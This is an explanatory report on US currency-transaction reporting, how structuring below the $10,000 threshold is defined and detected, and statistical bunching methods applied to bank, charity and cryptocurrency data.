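# Bunching of cash deposits below reporting thresholds and the detection of structuring

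## What must be reported at $10,000, and what counts as structuring?

Structuring means arranging cash transactions to keep a bank from sending the government a report that it would otherwise have to send. In the United States that report is usually the currency transaction report (CTR), which a bank files when one person deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a business day. For example, someone with $30,000 in cash could avoid a CTR by depositing $7,500 on each of four days. Splitting the deposits for that reason is a federal crime, even if the person earned the money honestly.

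Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, financial institutions must keep records and report certain transactions to the Treasury. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the act and receives the reports. People who split their cash to avoid a report may leave a run of similar deposits in one account, or a surplus of transactions just under $10,000 across many accounts, which economists call bunching. A similar problem now arises in regulating artificial intelligence, because some laws place duties on a developer once the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, and a developer might split a training run to stay below it. How well split cash can be detected depends first on what the rules require and who holds the records of smaller deposits.

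### A report on size and a report on suspicion

Under eCFR's *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a Treasury regulation, a bank must report any deposit, withdrawal, exchange or transfer that involves more than $10,000 in cash. A cash deposit of exactly $10,000 therefore requires no report. Cash here means coins and paper money of any country. FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a chapter of the bank examiners' manual from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the federal bank regulators, lists transactions that count, including deposits and withdrawals at a cash machine, loan payments in cash, and the exchange of small notes for large ones.

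Banks must file a report whether or not their staff suspect anything is wrong. Staff identify the person who handed over or received the cash and, if that person was acting for someone else, the customer they acted for. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.306 Filing of reports*, the bank then has 15 days to send the report to FinCEN and must keep a copy for five years. Exempt customers include other banks, government agencies, companies listed on the major stock exchanges and certain other businesses. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, interviewed banks about these exemptions for GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024). Large and regional banks generally made little use of them because an exemption took more time and money, and carried more compliance risk, than filing a report.

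A bank must use judgment to decide whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). FinCEN's published letter *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains the duty to an institution that had asked how far it must go in looking for structuring. A bank must file when a transaction, or several taken together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" an attempt to evade the BSA's requirements. SARs also cover suspected money laundering and other crimes. A customer can trigger a SAR without ever handling more than $10,000 in a day, and a customer who openly deposits $50,000 may trigger only a currency report.

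FinCEN expects every bank to have systems that can identify suspicious accounts, but it does not prescribe a single design. The letter ties the extent of monitoring to the bank's own risk, which depends on its products, the places it serves and its customers. Two banks could therefore reach different views of the same series of deposits while both running reasonable programs. Because suspicious activity reports record what banks noticed and found suspicious, they are not an accurate count of the structuring that took place.

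Officials at most of the law enforcement agencies that GAO interviewed said that criminals know about the currency report and change their behavior to avoid it. Many of these officials saw an advantage in this, since a customer who tries to avoid a currency report may behave oddly enough to prompt a suspicious activity report.

### Adding up one day's cash

A bank must treat several cash transactions as one if they total more than $10,000 in a business day and the bank knows that they are by, or on behalf of, the same person. The Treasury required financial institutions to add such transactions together, a process called aggregation, in 1987. Without aggregation, a customer could avoid a report by making two $6,000 deposits an hour apart.

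All of a bank's domestic branches count together for this purpose. If a customer deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon, the bank must file a currency report for $11,000. Cash in and cash out are totaled separately, so a $6,000 deposit and a $5,000 withdrawal on the same day do not require a report. Cash that arrives at night, on a weekend or on a holiday counts as received on the next business day. A shopkeeper who drops $6,000 into the night safe on Saturday and brings $5,000 to the counter on Monday is therefore treated as depositing $11,000 on Monday.

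The condition that the bank must know who is behind the transactions allows banks to differ in the information they collect. GAO found that some banks record the identity of the person at the counter for every cash transaction, while others start at a low figure such as $500. Three large banks interpreted the rules differently and did not collect this information for transactions below $10,000. At a bank like these three, a courier could deposit $4,000 into each of three customers' accounts in one day, and the bank might have no record that one person had brought in $12,000.

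The FFIEC's chapter follows FinCEN guidance in presuming that separately incorporated companies are separate persons, even if one individual owns them all. The bank adds their cash together only if it concludes that they do not operate independently, for instance because they share employees and an address, or because one company's account repeatedly pays another's expenses. If one person owns three independent, incorporated shops and a different employee deposits $9,000 for each shop on the same day, no currency report is due. But if the bank knows that the owner made all three deposits in person, it must file a report, because it must also add together cash deposited by the same person, in this case $27,000.

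### Purpose makes the offense

Banks aggregate cash transactions only within a single business day and within the same bank, but the definition of structuring has neither limit. Under the federal regulations, as set out in FFIEC's *Appendix G*, a person structures by carrying out or attempting cash transactions for the purpose of evading the currency report. That purpose is the only element that narrows the definition. The person may act alone, with others or for others, and the transactions may be "in any amount", at one or more institutions, on one or more days.

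FinCEN's 2005 letter distinguished two basic forms of structuring. In the first, a customer deposits cash on several days, each time under $10,000, to keep the bank from filing a currency report. In the second, broader form, one or more customers make multiple transactions, over one or more days and at one or more branches, to get around the currency report or another BSA requirement, such as the records banks must keep of funds transfers of $3,000 or more. When several people carry out the transactions, the practice is often called smurfing.

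Suppose a customer deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday, and again on Wednesday and Friday. The deposits total $29,700, but the bank does not have to file a currency report because no single day's total exceeds $10,000. She has committed a crime if she already had the whole sum on Monday and divided it to avoid the report, but not if she runs a restaurant that takes in about $9,900 between trips to the bank. The bank's record of the deposits would be the same in both cases.

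The FFIEC likewise says that a bank should not presume that a customer who deposits $9,900 on a Monday and another $9,900 that Wednesday is structuring. The bank may need to look into the nature of the deposits, the history of the account and what else it knows about the customer. FinCEN and the bank regulators returned to the question in guidance issued in October 2025. Structuring is difficult to detect in large part because a bank has to infer the customer's purpose from circumstances.

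Deposits do not have to be close to $10,000 to count as structuring. A person who deposits $3,000 a day for two weeks to avoid the report is structuring, but a search for transactions just under $10,000 would miss those deposits. People can also split the cash before it reaches the bank. The FFIEC describes people who use cash to buy money orders in small amounts, sometimes under $3,000 to avoid showing identification, and then deposit the money orders. Bank staff may recognize these money orders by their consecutive serial numbers, shared handwriting or the same small mark on each, but the account shows no cash deposit.

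The statute behind the definition, section 5324 of title 31 of the United States Code, covers somewhat more than splitting transactions. It also forbids causing a bank to fail to file a report, or to file one with a material omission or misstatement, in order to evade the reporting requirement. The prohibitions extend to attempts and to helping someone else. A customer who tries to deposit $12,000, learns that the teller will have to file a report, and takes back $3,000 for that reason falls under these prohibitions even though there is only one deposit.

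### Whether the $10,000 line still stands

The act of 1970 left the amount to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in a regulation completed in 1972. Structuring became a federal offense in its own right in 1986, a year before the aggregation rule, and in 1992 Congress authorized the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports. The Treasury has never adjusted the $10,000 threshold for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have cut the number of currency reports by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. Because $10,000 is a much more ordinary sum now than it was in 1972, more innocent transactions fall just above and just below the threshold.

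There have been several attempts to change the $10,000 threshold. Senator John Kennedy introduced the U.S. Congress's *STREAMLINE Act* (2025) in October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. The bill would raise the currency report threshold to $30,000 and have the Treasury adjust it for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). The effect would be large, since about 79 percent of the currency reports that institutions filed in fiscal years 2014 to 2023 were for $30,000 or less, according to GAO.

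In April 2026 FinCEN proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programs but left the thresholds unchanged. The chairman of a House subcommittee called this disappointing in his opening remarks at a hearing that July (House Financial Services Committee, *Davidson*). In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). Another FinCEN proposal, of November 17, covers only the checks that banks make on the owners of corporate customers, not other BSA requirements (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions To Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026). None of these steps had changed the $10,000 threshold by the end of November, and it appears to still apply in December 2026. If the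 Treasury raises it, any bunching that the reporting requirement causes should move to the new threshold. A threshold that varied with the length of a customer relationship would spread the bunching over several figures.

### Who holds the records below the line

FinCEN keeps the currency reports and the suspicious activity reports in one database. At the time of GAO's survey, 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies could search it directly under agreements with FinCEN, and nine federal agencies had permission to download the data into their own systems. Other agencies can ask FinCEN or a state coordinator to search it on their behalf.

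This database lacks ordinary deposits of less than $10,000. Institutions filed about 167.5 million currency reports in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. In GAO's breakdown by value, only 21,156 of them, roughly one in 7,900, had a missing value or a value under $10,000, while nearly 64 percent fell between $10,000 and $20,000. Some smaller deposits appear in reports on a day's combined total, and others appear in suspicious activity reports. Neither group is a fair sample of small deposits, because the first includes only customers whose cash added up to more than $10,000 and the second includes only those whom a bank already suspected.

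The rest stay in the banks' own account records. Investigators can get these records in a particular case, and FinCEN runs a program through which they can ask institutions to locate the accounts and transactions of people they suspect of money laundering or terrorism. This helps with a named suspect, but it does not show the government how many deposits of $9,900 Americans make, or whether they outnumber deposits of $9,400. Each bank can count its own deposits, but if a customer deposits $9,000 at each of three banks on the same day, each bank sees only one unremarkable deposit, even though the definition of structuring covers all three.

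FinCEN has made one exception. Since early 2025, it has issued temporary orders to money services businesses, such as check cashers and currency exchangers, in designated communities near the southwest border. The latest order covers certain ZIP codes in Texas and New Mexico from September 3, 2026 to March 1, 2027, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* (2026). It requires these businesses to file currency reports on cash transactions from $1,000 up to and including $10,000, a range that currency reports don't cover elsewhere. Customers may try to stay below the new threshold too, and FinCEN is already encouraging the businesses to report those who seem to be splitting transactions to keep below $1,000.

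## How is clustering below a threshold measured?

To investigate whether its customers are avoiding the currency report, a bank can compare the number of cash deposits between $9,500 and $10,000 last year with the number it would expect, estimated from deposits of other sizes. Economists developed this method of measuring bunching to study taxpayers whose reported incomes cluster near the point where a higher tax rate begins. It works for any list of amounts with a threshold, including card payments and cryptocurrency transfers.

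### From a list of deposits to a predicted curve

The analyst sorts the deposits into bins of equal width, such as $500, and counts the deposits in each bin. Large deposits are rarer than small ones, so over this range the counts usually fall as the amounts rise. The analyst then sets aside the bins on both sides of the threshold, because splitting would change those counts, and fits a smooth curve to the rest. The curve is normally a polynomial:

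predicted count = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₚxᵖ

Here x is the midpoint of a bin, and the degree p limits how often the curve can bend. Extending the curve across the gap gives a predicted count for each bin the analyst excluded. These predictions form the counterfactual distribution, an estimate of how the deposits would look without the threshold.

Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, applied the standard method to American charities, which could file a shorter annual return if their gross receipts were below a threshold that was $100,000 for many years. Marx sorted 264,770 observations into $1,000 bins, left out the bins from $80,000 to $130,000, and fitted a polynomial of degree 3 to the remaining counts. Marx found more charities just below the threshold than the curve predicted, and fewer just above it.

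The analyst has to judge how much data near the threshold to leave out. If the gap is too narrow, some of the split deposits stay in the data used to fit the curve and raise its prediction. If the gap is too wide, the curve has to span a long range with no data.

### Excess mass and missing mass

A cash deposit that exceeds $10,000 by a single dollar triggers a report on the whole deposit. Economists call such a jump a notch, as opposed to a kink, where only the rate on additional dollars changes. Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using notches to uncover optimization frictions and structural elasticities*, explained that a tax notch produces excess mass on the low-tax side of the threshold and missing mass on the high-tax side. An excess of deposits below the reporting threshold is more convincing evidence of avoidance if there is also a shortfall above it.

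Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023), in *Searching for Smurfs*, a study of a Danish bank, combined the surplus and the shortfall in one measure, ζ (zeta):

ζ = Σ (observed − predicted), over the bins just below the threshold, + Σ (predicted − observed), over the bins just above it

The observed and predicted values are shares of all transactions. Suppose a bank receives about 20,000 cash deposits a year, and 60 customers who would each have deposited just under $20,000 make two deposits of just under $10,000 instead. This adds 120 deposits below the $10,000 threshold and removes 60 above it, so ζ is 180 divided by 20,000, or 0.9 percent. That is three times the share of deposits that were split, 0.3 percent, because ζ counts each missing deposit and the two that replaced it.

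In this example, the missing deposits would have been just under $20,000, well away from the threshold. If a customer splits $30,000, the missing deposit is at $30,000. The surplus below the threshold is usually easier to see than the shortfall because it gathers in a narrow range of amounts, while the shortfall can spread over a wide one.

A positive ζ could still be due to chance, so Jensen and colleagues used the bootstrap to estimate how much ζ varies between samples. They drew a new sample of the same size from the bank's transactions, returning each transaction after drawing it, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They refitted the curve to this sample, recalculated ζ, and repeated the procedure 10,000 times. The lower confidence limit is the value that only 5 percent of these results fall below. They treated a limit above zero as a sign of splitting, and did not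 need an upper limit because splitting can only raise ζ.

### An excess of 120 deposits

Suppose the curve predicts 400 deposits between $9,500 and $10,000, and the bank finds 520. If deposits are independent, the standard deviation of their number is about the square root of the expected number, which is 20 here. The excess of 120 is six standard deviations, and chance alone would almost never produce it.

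Yet the bank would have received 400 of the 520 deposits anyway, so an investigator who treated all 520 as structuring would be wrong about at least 400 of them, or about 77 percent. The test shows that there are more deposits than expected below the threshold, but it cannot identify which customers were avoiding a report. To identify them, a bank has to examine each customer's deposits over time, as its detection rules do.

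More data makes it easier to detect an excess of deposits below the threshold, but not to identify which deposits make up the excess. If a much larger bank expected 40,000 deposits in the same range and found 41,200, the excess would again be six standard deviations, but about 97 percent of the deposits would be ordinary.

The calculation also assumes that deposits are independent, though they often are not. One restaurant that deposits about $9,700 on 120 days a year could account for the entire excess. A bootstrap that draws individual deposits treats these as 120 separate pieces of evidence. Drawing whole customers, with all of their deposits, would give a more reliable limit. *Causal Inference under Kink Bunching* (Lu, Wang and Xie, 2024) does this with patients in a study of Chinese medical insurance.

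### Round numbers

People often choose round numbers even when no rule gives them a reason to. *Coarse Wage-Setting and Behavioral Firms* (Reyes, 2022) found that the salaries of 280 million new hires in Brazil tended to cluster at round figures. *Monopsony and Employer Mis-optimization Explain Why Wages Bunch at Round Numbers* (Dube, Manning and Naidu) found considerable bunching at round numbers in administrative records of hourly wages. Cash deposits are also more likely to be round because notes come in fixed denominations. For example, a deposit of $10,000 may simply be one hundred $100 bills.

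The heap of deposits at exactly $10,000 is especially hard to handle. These deposits need no report, so they belong below the line. Suppose 150 customers deposit exactly $10,000 because it is a convenient sum. Counting them in the bin below the line adds 150 to the excess, while counting them in the bin above fills part of any shortfall there and reduces the combined measure by 150. The choice of bin therefore changes the result by 300 deposits, more than twice the excess in the earlier example. Leaving these deposits out avoids the problem, but it also discards any customer who cut a $12,000 deposit to $10,000 to avoid the report.

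Analysts can allow for round numbers by estimating a separate bump at each one when they fit the curve. They can also repeat the test at a placebo threshold, an amount where no reporting duty begins. If the surplus is as large at $5,000 or $20,000 as at $10,000, the reporting rule probably did not cause it. The placebo should be about as round as the real threshold, since more deposits are likely to heap at $10,000 than at $9,000 or $11,000 even without a rule.

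A threshold that moves provides a better check, because clustering caused by a habit of using round numbers should not move with it. The insurance program that Lu and colleagues studied stopped reimbursing outpatient care once a patient's spending for the year reached a cap, which rose from 600 yuan in 2011 to 800 in 2012. Using the 2012 data, they estimated that the patients who cut back most to stay at the 800 cap gave up 174 yuan of care. The same procedure gave 1 yuan at the old cap of 600 and about 5 at 650, which had never been a cap. If round numbers had caused the cluster at 800, there should have been one at 600 too. Lu and colleagues also used a placebo group, members of a parallel program with much higher caps, to estimate how spending would be distributed without a cap nearby.

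American banks cannot make this before-and-after comparison because the $10,000 threshold has never moved. Money services businesses covered by the temporary orders near the southwest border could make one at $1,000, using their transactions from before and after the lower threshold took effect. If Congress raised the currency threshold to $30,000, banks could see how much of any cluster below $10,000 disappeared. For a placebo group, a bank could use businesses it has exempted from currency reports, but they are few and their cash habits may differ from those of other customers.

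### How much depends on the curve

The six standard deviations in the earlier example assume that 400 was the right prediction. If the right number was 440, the excess is 80, or a little under four standard deviations. If it was 520, there is no excess. The analyst never observes the deposits that customers would have made without the threshold, and different reasonable curves can give different predictions.

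Song (2024), in *Identification and Inference in General Bunching Designs*, used American tax records for married couples to estimate how strongly reported income responds to tax rates. With the conventional method, the estimate fell from 0.44 to 0.30 as the degree of the polynomial rose from 7 to 10. Song's own method first undoes the estimated response in the data above the threshold and then fits the curve. Its estimates barely changed between degrees 5 and 11.

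A larger sample does not remove this uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, proved for tax kinks that two different strengths of response, each paired with a different underlying distribution, can produce exactly the same observed data. Unless the data are too weak to be of any use, the error of the best possible estimate is of the order

√((γ + d) / (nd²)) + dˢ

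where n is the number of observations, d is the size of the change in incentives, γ is the share of observations that would be at the threshold anyway, and s, between 0 and 1, describes how smooth the underlying distribution is. The square root shrinks as n grows. The term dˢ does not contain n, so it stays the same however much data the analyst collects. A bootstrap measures only the variation that comes from sampling. With enough deposits, it can put a very tight limit around a wrong answer.

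Huang's proof does not carry over directly to the currency report, which is a notch. Marx notes that researchers can in principle measure the size of the response to a notch without assuming a shape for the curve, at least when people face the notch only once. But bank customers face the $10,000 line every time they bring in cash. Marx shows that repetition causes a separate problem, because a charity that holds down its receipts this year tends to start from a lower figure next year. Over time, the threshold therefore changes the number of charities at amounts far from it, including the amounts used to fit the curve.

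In an earlier draft, Marx (2018) found that the standard method overstated bunching among charities by a factor of two or three. In simulations based on household incomes, it also falsely detected bunching considerably more often than the intended 5 percent of the time. Methods that followed the same charities or households from year to year largely avoided these errors. Similar errors could occur with cash deposits, because a shop that goes to the bank early to stay under $10,000 may make more deposits of $6,000 or $7,000 as well as more of $9,900.

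### A Danish bank's confidential thresholds

Jensen and colleagues tested for splitting at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients, where Jensen worked. Like other banks, Spar Nord raises alerts on transactions that reach certain secret amounts. Customers can deliberately keep transactions just below a threshold only if they have learned what it is, so the study tested for leaks. Cases in which bank employees had helped criminals launder money partly prompted the study.

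The method assumes two things about how people launder money. The first is that they do not split the very largest transactions, so the far end of the distribution is undisturbed and can help to fit the curve. The bank's anti-money-laundering staff thought this likely for the transactions in question. The second is that launderers who know the threshold have an incentive to stay below it but close to it, because splitting the money into smaller deposits would take more time and effort. Jensen and colleagues say that both assumptions "remain untested." A launderer who splits money into much smaller amounts would violate the second, and those amounts would fall in the bins used to fit the curve, where the method treats them as ordinary.

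They examined two kinds of transaction from 2019, about 50,000 of type A and 250,000 of type B. To protect the thresholds, they did not disclose what the types were, so the transactions may not have been in cash. They converted each amount t to ln(t) − ln(T), where T is the threshold. This puts the threshold at zero and makes equal distances represent equal ratios between amounts. On this scale the amounts roughly followed a normal distribution. They fitted a polynomial whose degree was half the number of bins, leaving out one bin below the threshold and one to three above it.

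They first tried the method on simulated data drawn from normal distributions resembling the real data. To add splitting, they randomly picked some transactions above the threshold and replaced each with several equal ones below it. With a $10,000 threshold, for example, a $24,000 transaction might become three of $7,000, with the remaining $3,000 left out. They split either 0.1 percent or 0.5 percent of all transactions. On average, a little more than two new transactions replaced each original.

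The table gives their estimates of ζ in percent, with the lower confidence limit in parentheses. The column headings show how many bins they left out above the threshold. The last row uses the real transactions with a false but realistic threshold.

| Data | Type A, one bin | Type A, two bins | Type B, one bin | Type B, two bins | Type B, three bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no splitting | −0.06 (−0.32) | −0.46 (−0.85) | −0.02 (−0.17) | −0.02 (−0.23) | −0.05 (−0.48) |
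| Simulated, 0.1% split | 0.19 (−0.06) | −0.15 (−0.57) | 0.26 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.10) | 0.27 (−0.10) |
| Simulated, 0.5% split | 1.20 (0.90) | 1.05 (0.61) | 1.25 (1.08) | 1.50 (1.29) | 1.88 (1.47) |
| Real, true threshold | −0.97 (−1.25) | −3.22 (−3.61) | 0.12 (−0.01) | −0.27 (−0.45) | −0.46 (−0.83) |
| Real, false threshold | −0.53 (−0.76) | −1.40 (−1.72) | −0.15 (−0.28) | 0.05 (−0.22) | 0.29 (−0.23) |

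At 0.5 percent, the test detected splitting in every version. At 0.1 percent, it detected no splitting in type A and found it in two of the three versions of type B. It raised no false alarm on the simulated data without splitting. Each result comes from a single simulated data set, so these results do not show how often the test would succeed or raise a false alarm over repeated simulations.

On the real transactions, no lower limit was above zero, although one type B limit came close at −0.01. Jensen and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of splitting, and therefore no evidence that the thresholds had leaked. They added that the result raises confidence in the bank's controls but cannot prove that they work.

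### How much splitting the Danish test could have missed

The bins in this study are much wider than the phrase "just below the threshold" suggests. Jensen and colleagues set the number of bins, k, with a standard rule called Doane's formula:

k = 1 + log₂(n) + log₂(1 + |g| / σ)

where n is the number of transactions, g is the skewness of the data (how lopsided they are) and σ is the standard error of the skewness. The width of each bin is the range of the data divided by k − 1. For 50,000 transactions with little skew, the formula gives about 17 bins, which matches the 17 that Jensen and colleagues plotted for type A in their preprint. Their simulated data have a standard deviation of 1.8, and without the highest and lowest 0.1 percent they cover a range of about 11.1. Each bin is therefore about 0.69 wide on the logarithmic scale.

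Since e^−0.69 is about 0.5, the bin below the threshold reaches down to about half the threshold. The result for type B is nearly the same. With a threshold of $10,000, the test would check for too many transactions between roughly $5,000 and $10,000. Skewed data would have more bins, but even a skewness of 0.5 would raise the lower edge only to about $5,900.

Wide bins make it harder to detect people who keep their transactions just below the threshold. In the simulated type A data, about 3,800 ordinary transactions fall in the bin below the threshold. The 106 transactions that Jensen and colleagues added in the 0.1 percent simulation are less than two standard deviations of that number. If all 106 were within 5 percent of the threshold, where only about 220 ordinary transactions fall, they would be about seven standard deviations. The simulation instead spread them across the whole bin,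 which favors a wide-bin test over a narrow-bin one. If launderers do stay just below the threshold, as Jensen and colleagues assume, narrower bins should detect them much more easily.

Wide bins each cover many round numbers, so most individual heaps matter less. A heap exactly at the threshold can still mislead, because the article counts a transaction equal to the threshold as below it, although under the bank's rule it has reached the threshold. If the secret threshold is a round amount, this would make splitting appear more common than it is.

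The negative estimates for type A are more troubling. A negative ζ means fewer transactions below the threshold, or more above it, than the curve predicted, which is the opposite of what splitting does. The estimate of −3.22 is more than 13 standard errors below zero, judging by the distance to its confidence limit, so chance cannot explain it. The estimates were also clearly negative at the false threshold, where nobody had a reason to change the size of a transaction. The most likely explanation is that the polynomial did not fit the real data. After two bins above the threshold were left out, only about three remained on that side for fitting the curve, and each contained less than 2 percent of the transactions.

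These errors are about as large as the effect the test was supposed to find, or larger. In the type A simulation with two bins left out, splitting 0.5 percent of transactions raised ζ by about 1.5 points. If the poor fit alone produced the −3.22 in the real data, customers would have had to split roughly 1.2 percent of transactions to raise the lower limit above zero. With one bin left out, the corresponding figure is about 0.5 percent. The simulations could not reveal this weakness because they used perfectly normal data, which a polynomial fits well.

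The curve fitted type B much better. The estimates of ζ from the real data lie between −0.46 and 0.12, far below the 1.25 to 1.88 from splitting 0.5 percent of the simulated transactions. Splitting on that scale, in the form the study simulated, probably did not occur. Splitting of 0.1 percent remains possible, because it would raise ζ by only about 0.3 points, and the curve may have been wrong by that much.

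Jensen and colleagues also compared transactions from before and after Spar Nord stopped using the type A threshold, sometime in 2020 or 2021. They compared the last month before the change with the same month a year later, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the amount at which the cumulative shares of two samples differ most. The p-value was 0.26, so chance could easily produce a difference this large. Using two months of data gave almost the same result.

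This test does not depend on a fitted curve, but it is too weak to add much. At the 2019 rate, a month contains about 4,200 type A transactions. The cumulative shares of two samples that size must differ by about 3 percentage points at some amount to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Splitting 0.5 percent of transactions, as in the simulations, would shift the cumulative share by only about half a point. Differences were significant over longer periods, but those periods overlapped with Denmark's Covid-19 lockdown, which Jensen and colleagues believe changed the transactions for unrelated reasons.

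Even a launderer who knew Spar Nord's thresholds would have had less reason to stay just below them than the method assumes, because the bank did not flag every transaction above a threshold and its other rules could flag transactions below one. The American $10,000 reporting threshold, by contrast, is public and has few exceptions, so the lack of bunching at Spar Nord is a poor guide to what American banks would find in their cash records.

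## What do transaction records show just below reporting thresholds?

No public study seems to have used bank records to plot American cash deposits around $10,000, though banks or regulators may have made such plots privately. The public can see only the sizes of transactions that banks reported, nearly all of them above $10,000, and some figures on people whom investigators had already singled out. The most direct public evidence of bunching below a published anti-money-laundering threshold comes from cryptocurrency exchanges, where the threshold is about $1,000 and anyone can download the trades.

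### Reported cash above $10,000

GAO sorted the 167.5 million currency reports from fiscal years 2014 to 2023 by amount. GAO's *Money Laundering* (1993) did the same for 9.2 million records of businesses' cash transactions in 1992, counting a report once for each business it named.

| Amount | Business records, 1992 | All reports, fiscal 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 (or missing) | 0.7% | 0.01% |
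| $10,000 to $20,000 | 55.5% | 63.9% |
| $20,000 to $30,000 | 16.5% | 15.1% |
| $30,000 to $50,000 | 12.2% | 10.0% |
| Over $50,000 | 15.0% | 11.0% |

Most reports are for amounts not far above the reporting threshold. GAO calculated that raising the threshold to $20,000 would have cut the reports filed in fiscal 2023 by 65 percent. Only about 7 percent of the decade's reports were for more than $72,880, the threshold adjusted for inflation.

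These figures can be checked for a shortfall of deposits above $10,000, but not for a surplus below it. In the 1992 data, the number of records above an amount x is roughly proportional to x^−1.175 for amounts between $15,000 and $50,000. Extending this curve down to $10,000 predicts 3.48 million records between $10,000 and $15,000. The actual number was 3.49 million, so there is no visible shortfall.

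This check would miss a good deal of splitting. The curve's exponent varies between 1.14 and 1.21 from one band to the next, which is enough to hide a shortfall of 3 or 4 percent. If customers split the same proportion of transactions at every size, the curve would keep its shape and no shortfall would appear. A record of $12,000 may also be two deposits of $6,000 added together. The more recent figures are no better, because their lowest band is $10,000 wide.

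As in the recent data, the few records under $10,000 are not a representative sample of small deposits. Some of the 66,905 small records may exist because the Treasury encouraged banks in 1992 to use the currency report for suspicious transactions of any size. But banks marked only 31,879 business records of any size as suspicious, so more than half of the small ones must have another explanation.

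The reports show that much ordinary commerce takes place near the reporting threshold. Businesses accounted for 92 percent of the 1992 reports, and the 100 businesses with the most records were mainly chain stores and restaurants. A restaurant that usually deposits $12,000 will have slow days when it deposits $9,500.

### Investigated and prosecuted customers

Bank staff and investigators say that some people avoid the report. Many of the bank and credit union representatives GAO interviewed said that some customers who seem uncomfortable giving personal information cancel a large transaction or break it up. Drug Enforcement Administration officials said that most drug sellers try to stay below $10,000. Neither group gave figures on how often this happens or the amounts involved.

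Court cases give the amounts of some individual transactions. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1994, a gambler who owed money to a casino used cash to buy cashier's checks from several banks, each for less than $10,000. But cases like this cannot show how common such transactions are, because prosecutors bring a structuring charge only when they find one. Every case file would contain split deposits whether one customer in 100 splits them or one in 10,000.

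Prosecuted cases probably also exaggerate how close to $10,000 people keep their deposits. A run of $9,900 deposits is easier to notice than a run of $3,000 deposits, and it is better evidence that the customer knew about the report and meant to avoid it. Customers who chose smaller or more irregular amounts are less likely to be prosecuted.

Figures on investigations have the same weakness. Criminal investigators at the IRS, the federal tax agency, reviewed the cases they had opened solely because of a currency report. In 67 or 74 percent of them, depending on the years counted, the main subject had at least one report below $20,000 that combined several transactions from the same day. Two $9,000 deposits at different branches would produce such a report, but so would a shop's twice-daily trips to the bank. Since about 64 percent of all currency reports are for $20,000 or less, the investigators'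 percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison group of customers not under investigation.

Another approach is to study what banks report as suspicious. *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), a conference paper, examined ten years of suspicious activity reports. It argued that criminals found it harder to give a plausible reason for depositing cash, so they had to structure more deposits below $10,000. The argument is reasonable, but reports could also increase because banks monitor deposits more closely. The reports also don't show the distribution of all deposits, which is needed to test for bunching.

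### A $1,000 threshold on cryptocurrency exchanges

*How strong are international standards in practice* (Nershi 2025) studies cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers trade Bitcoin and similar assets for ordinary money. Many exchanges publish the time, price and quantity of every trade, which gives researchers data they lack for cash. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, recommended that exchanges check a customer's identity for transactions worth 1,000 dollars or euros or more. Japan set its threshold at 100,000 yen. Customers who have passed the check once can trade any amount afterwards.

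Unlike a cash deposit of exactly $10,000, which requires no report, a trade of exactly $1,000 requires a check. People who trade $1,000 because it is a round number therefore cannot be mistaken for people avoiding the rule.

Nershi collected about 150 million trades on 66 exchanges in 12 countries between July 1 and September 3, 2020. The final sample covered only 22 exchanges and 45 trading pairs, such as Bitcoin and dollars on one exchange. Many of the others had too little trading for the method to work.

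Exchanges in the United States and Australia had to check every customer's identity. Those in Japan and the European Union had to do so only for trades at or above the threshold, and some countries, including Turkey, had no rule yet. If customers were avoiding the identity check, trades should have clustered below the threshold only where the threshold determined who was checked.

For each group, Nershi counted trades between 750 and 1,250 dollars or euros in bins of 10, then fitted a third-degree polynomial to the counts, leaving out the 100 dollars or euros just below the threshold. Nershi measured bunching as the number of trades in that excluded range above the fitted curve.

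### How large the clusters were

Nershi found significant bunching in five of the six combinations of cryptocurrency and currency on exchanges that checked customers for transactions at or above the threshold. The bunching estimates were about 2 to 3 for most of these combinations and about 8 for trades between Bitcoin and yen. Trades between Ethereum, the study's other cryptocurrency, and yen showed no bunching below the threshold.

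Nershi describes these results as two to three times, and eight times, as many trades as expected. The formula in the article implies a much smaller effect:

estimate = (observed trades − predicted trades in the range) / (average predicted trades in one bin)

Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 trades in each of the range's ten bins, or 10,000 in all, and 12,500 take place. The surplus of 2,500 is two and a half times the predicted count for one bin, so the estimate is 2.5, but there are only 25 percent more trades than predicted. On this reading, exchanges had roughly 20 to 30 percent more trades than expected just below the dollar and euro thresholds, and about 80 percent more in the Bitcoin trades for yen. The most extreme example in the article is Coinmetro, an Estonian exchange with an estimate of 58.8, which works out to nearly seven times as many trades as predicted rather than the 59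 times that Nershi reports.

The value of the surplus also fits the smaller effect. Nershi put it at between $8.6 million and $246.8 million for Bitcoin, depending on the currency. The lowest figure is presumably for dollar trades, which were the fewest, at about 162,000 within $250 of the threshold. At $950 each, $8.6 million is about 9,000 trades, or a little under three times the 3,200 or so in an average bin.

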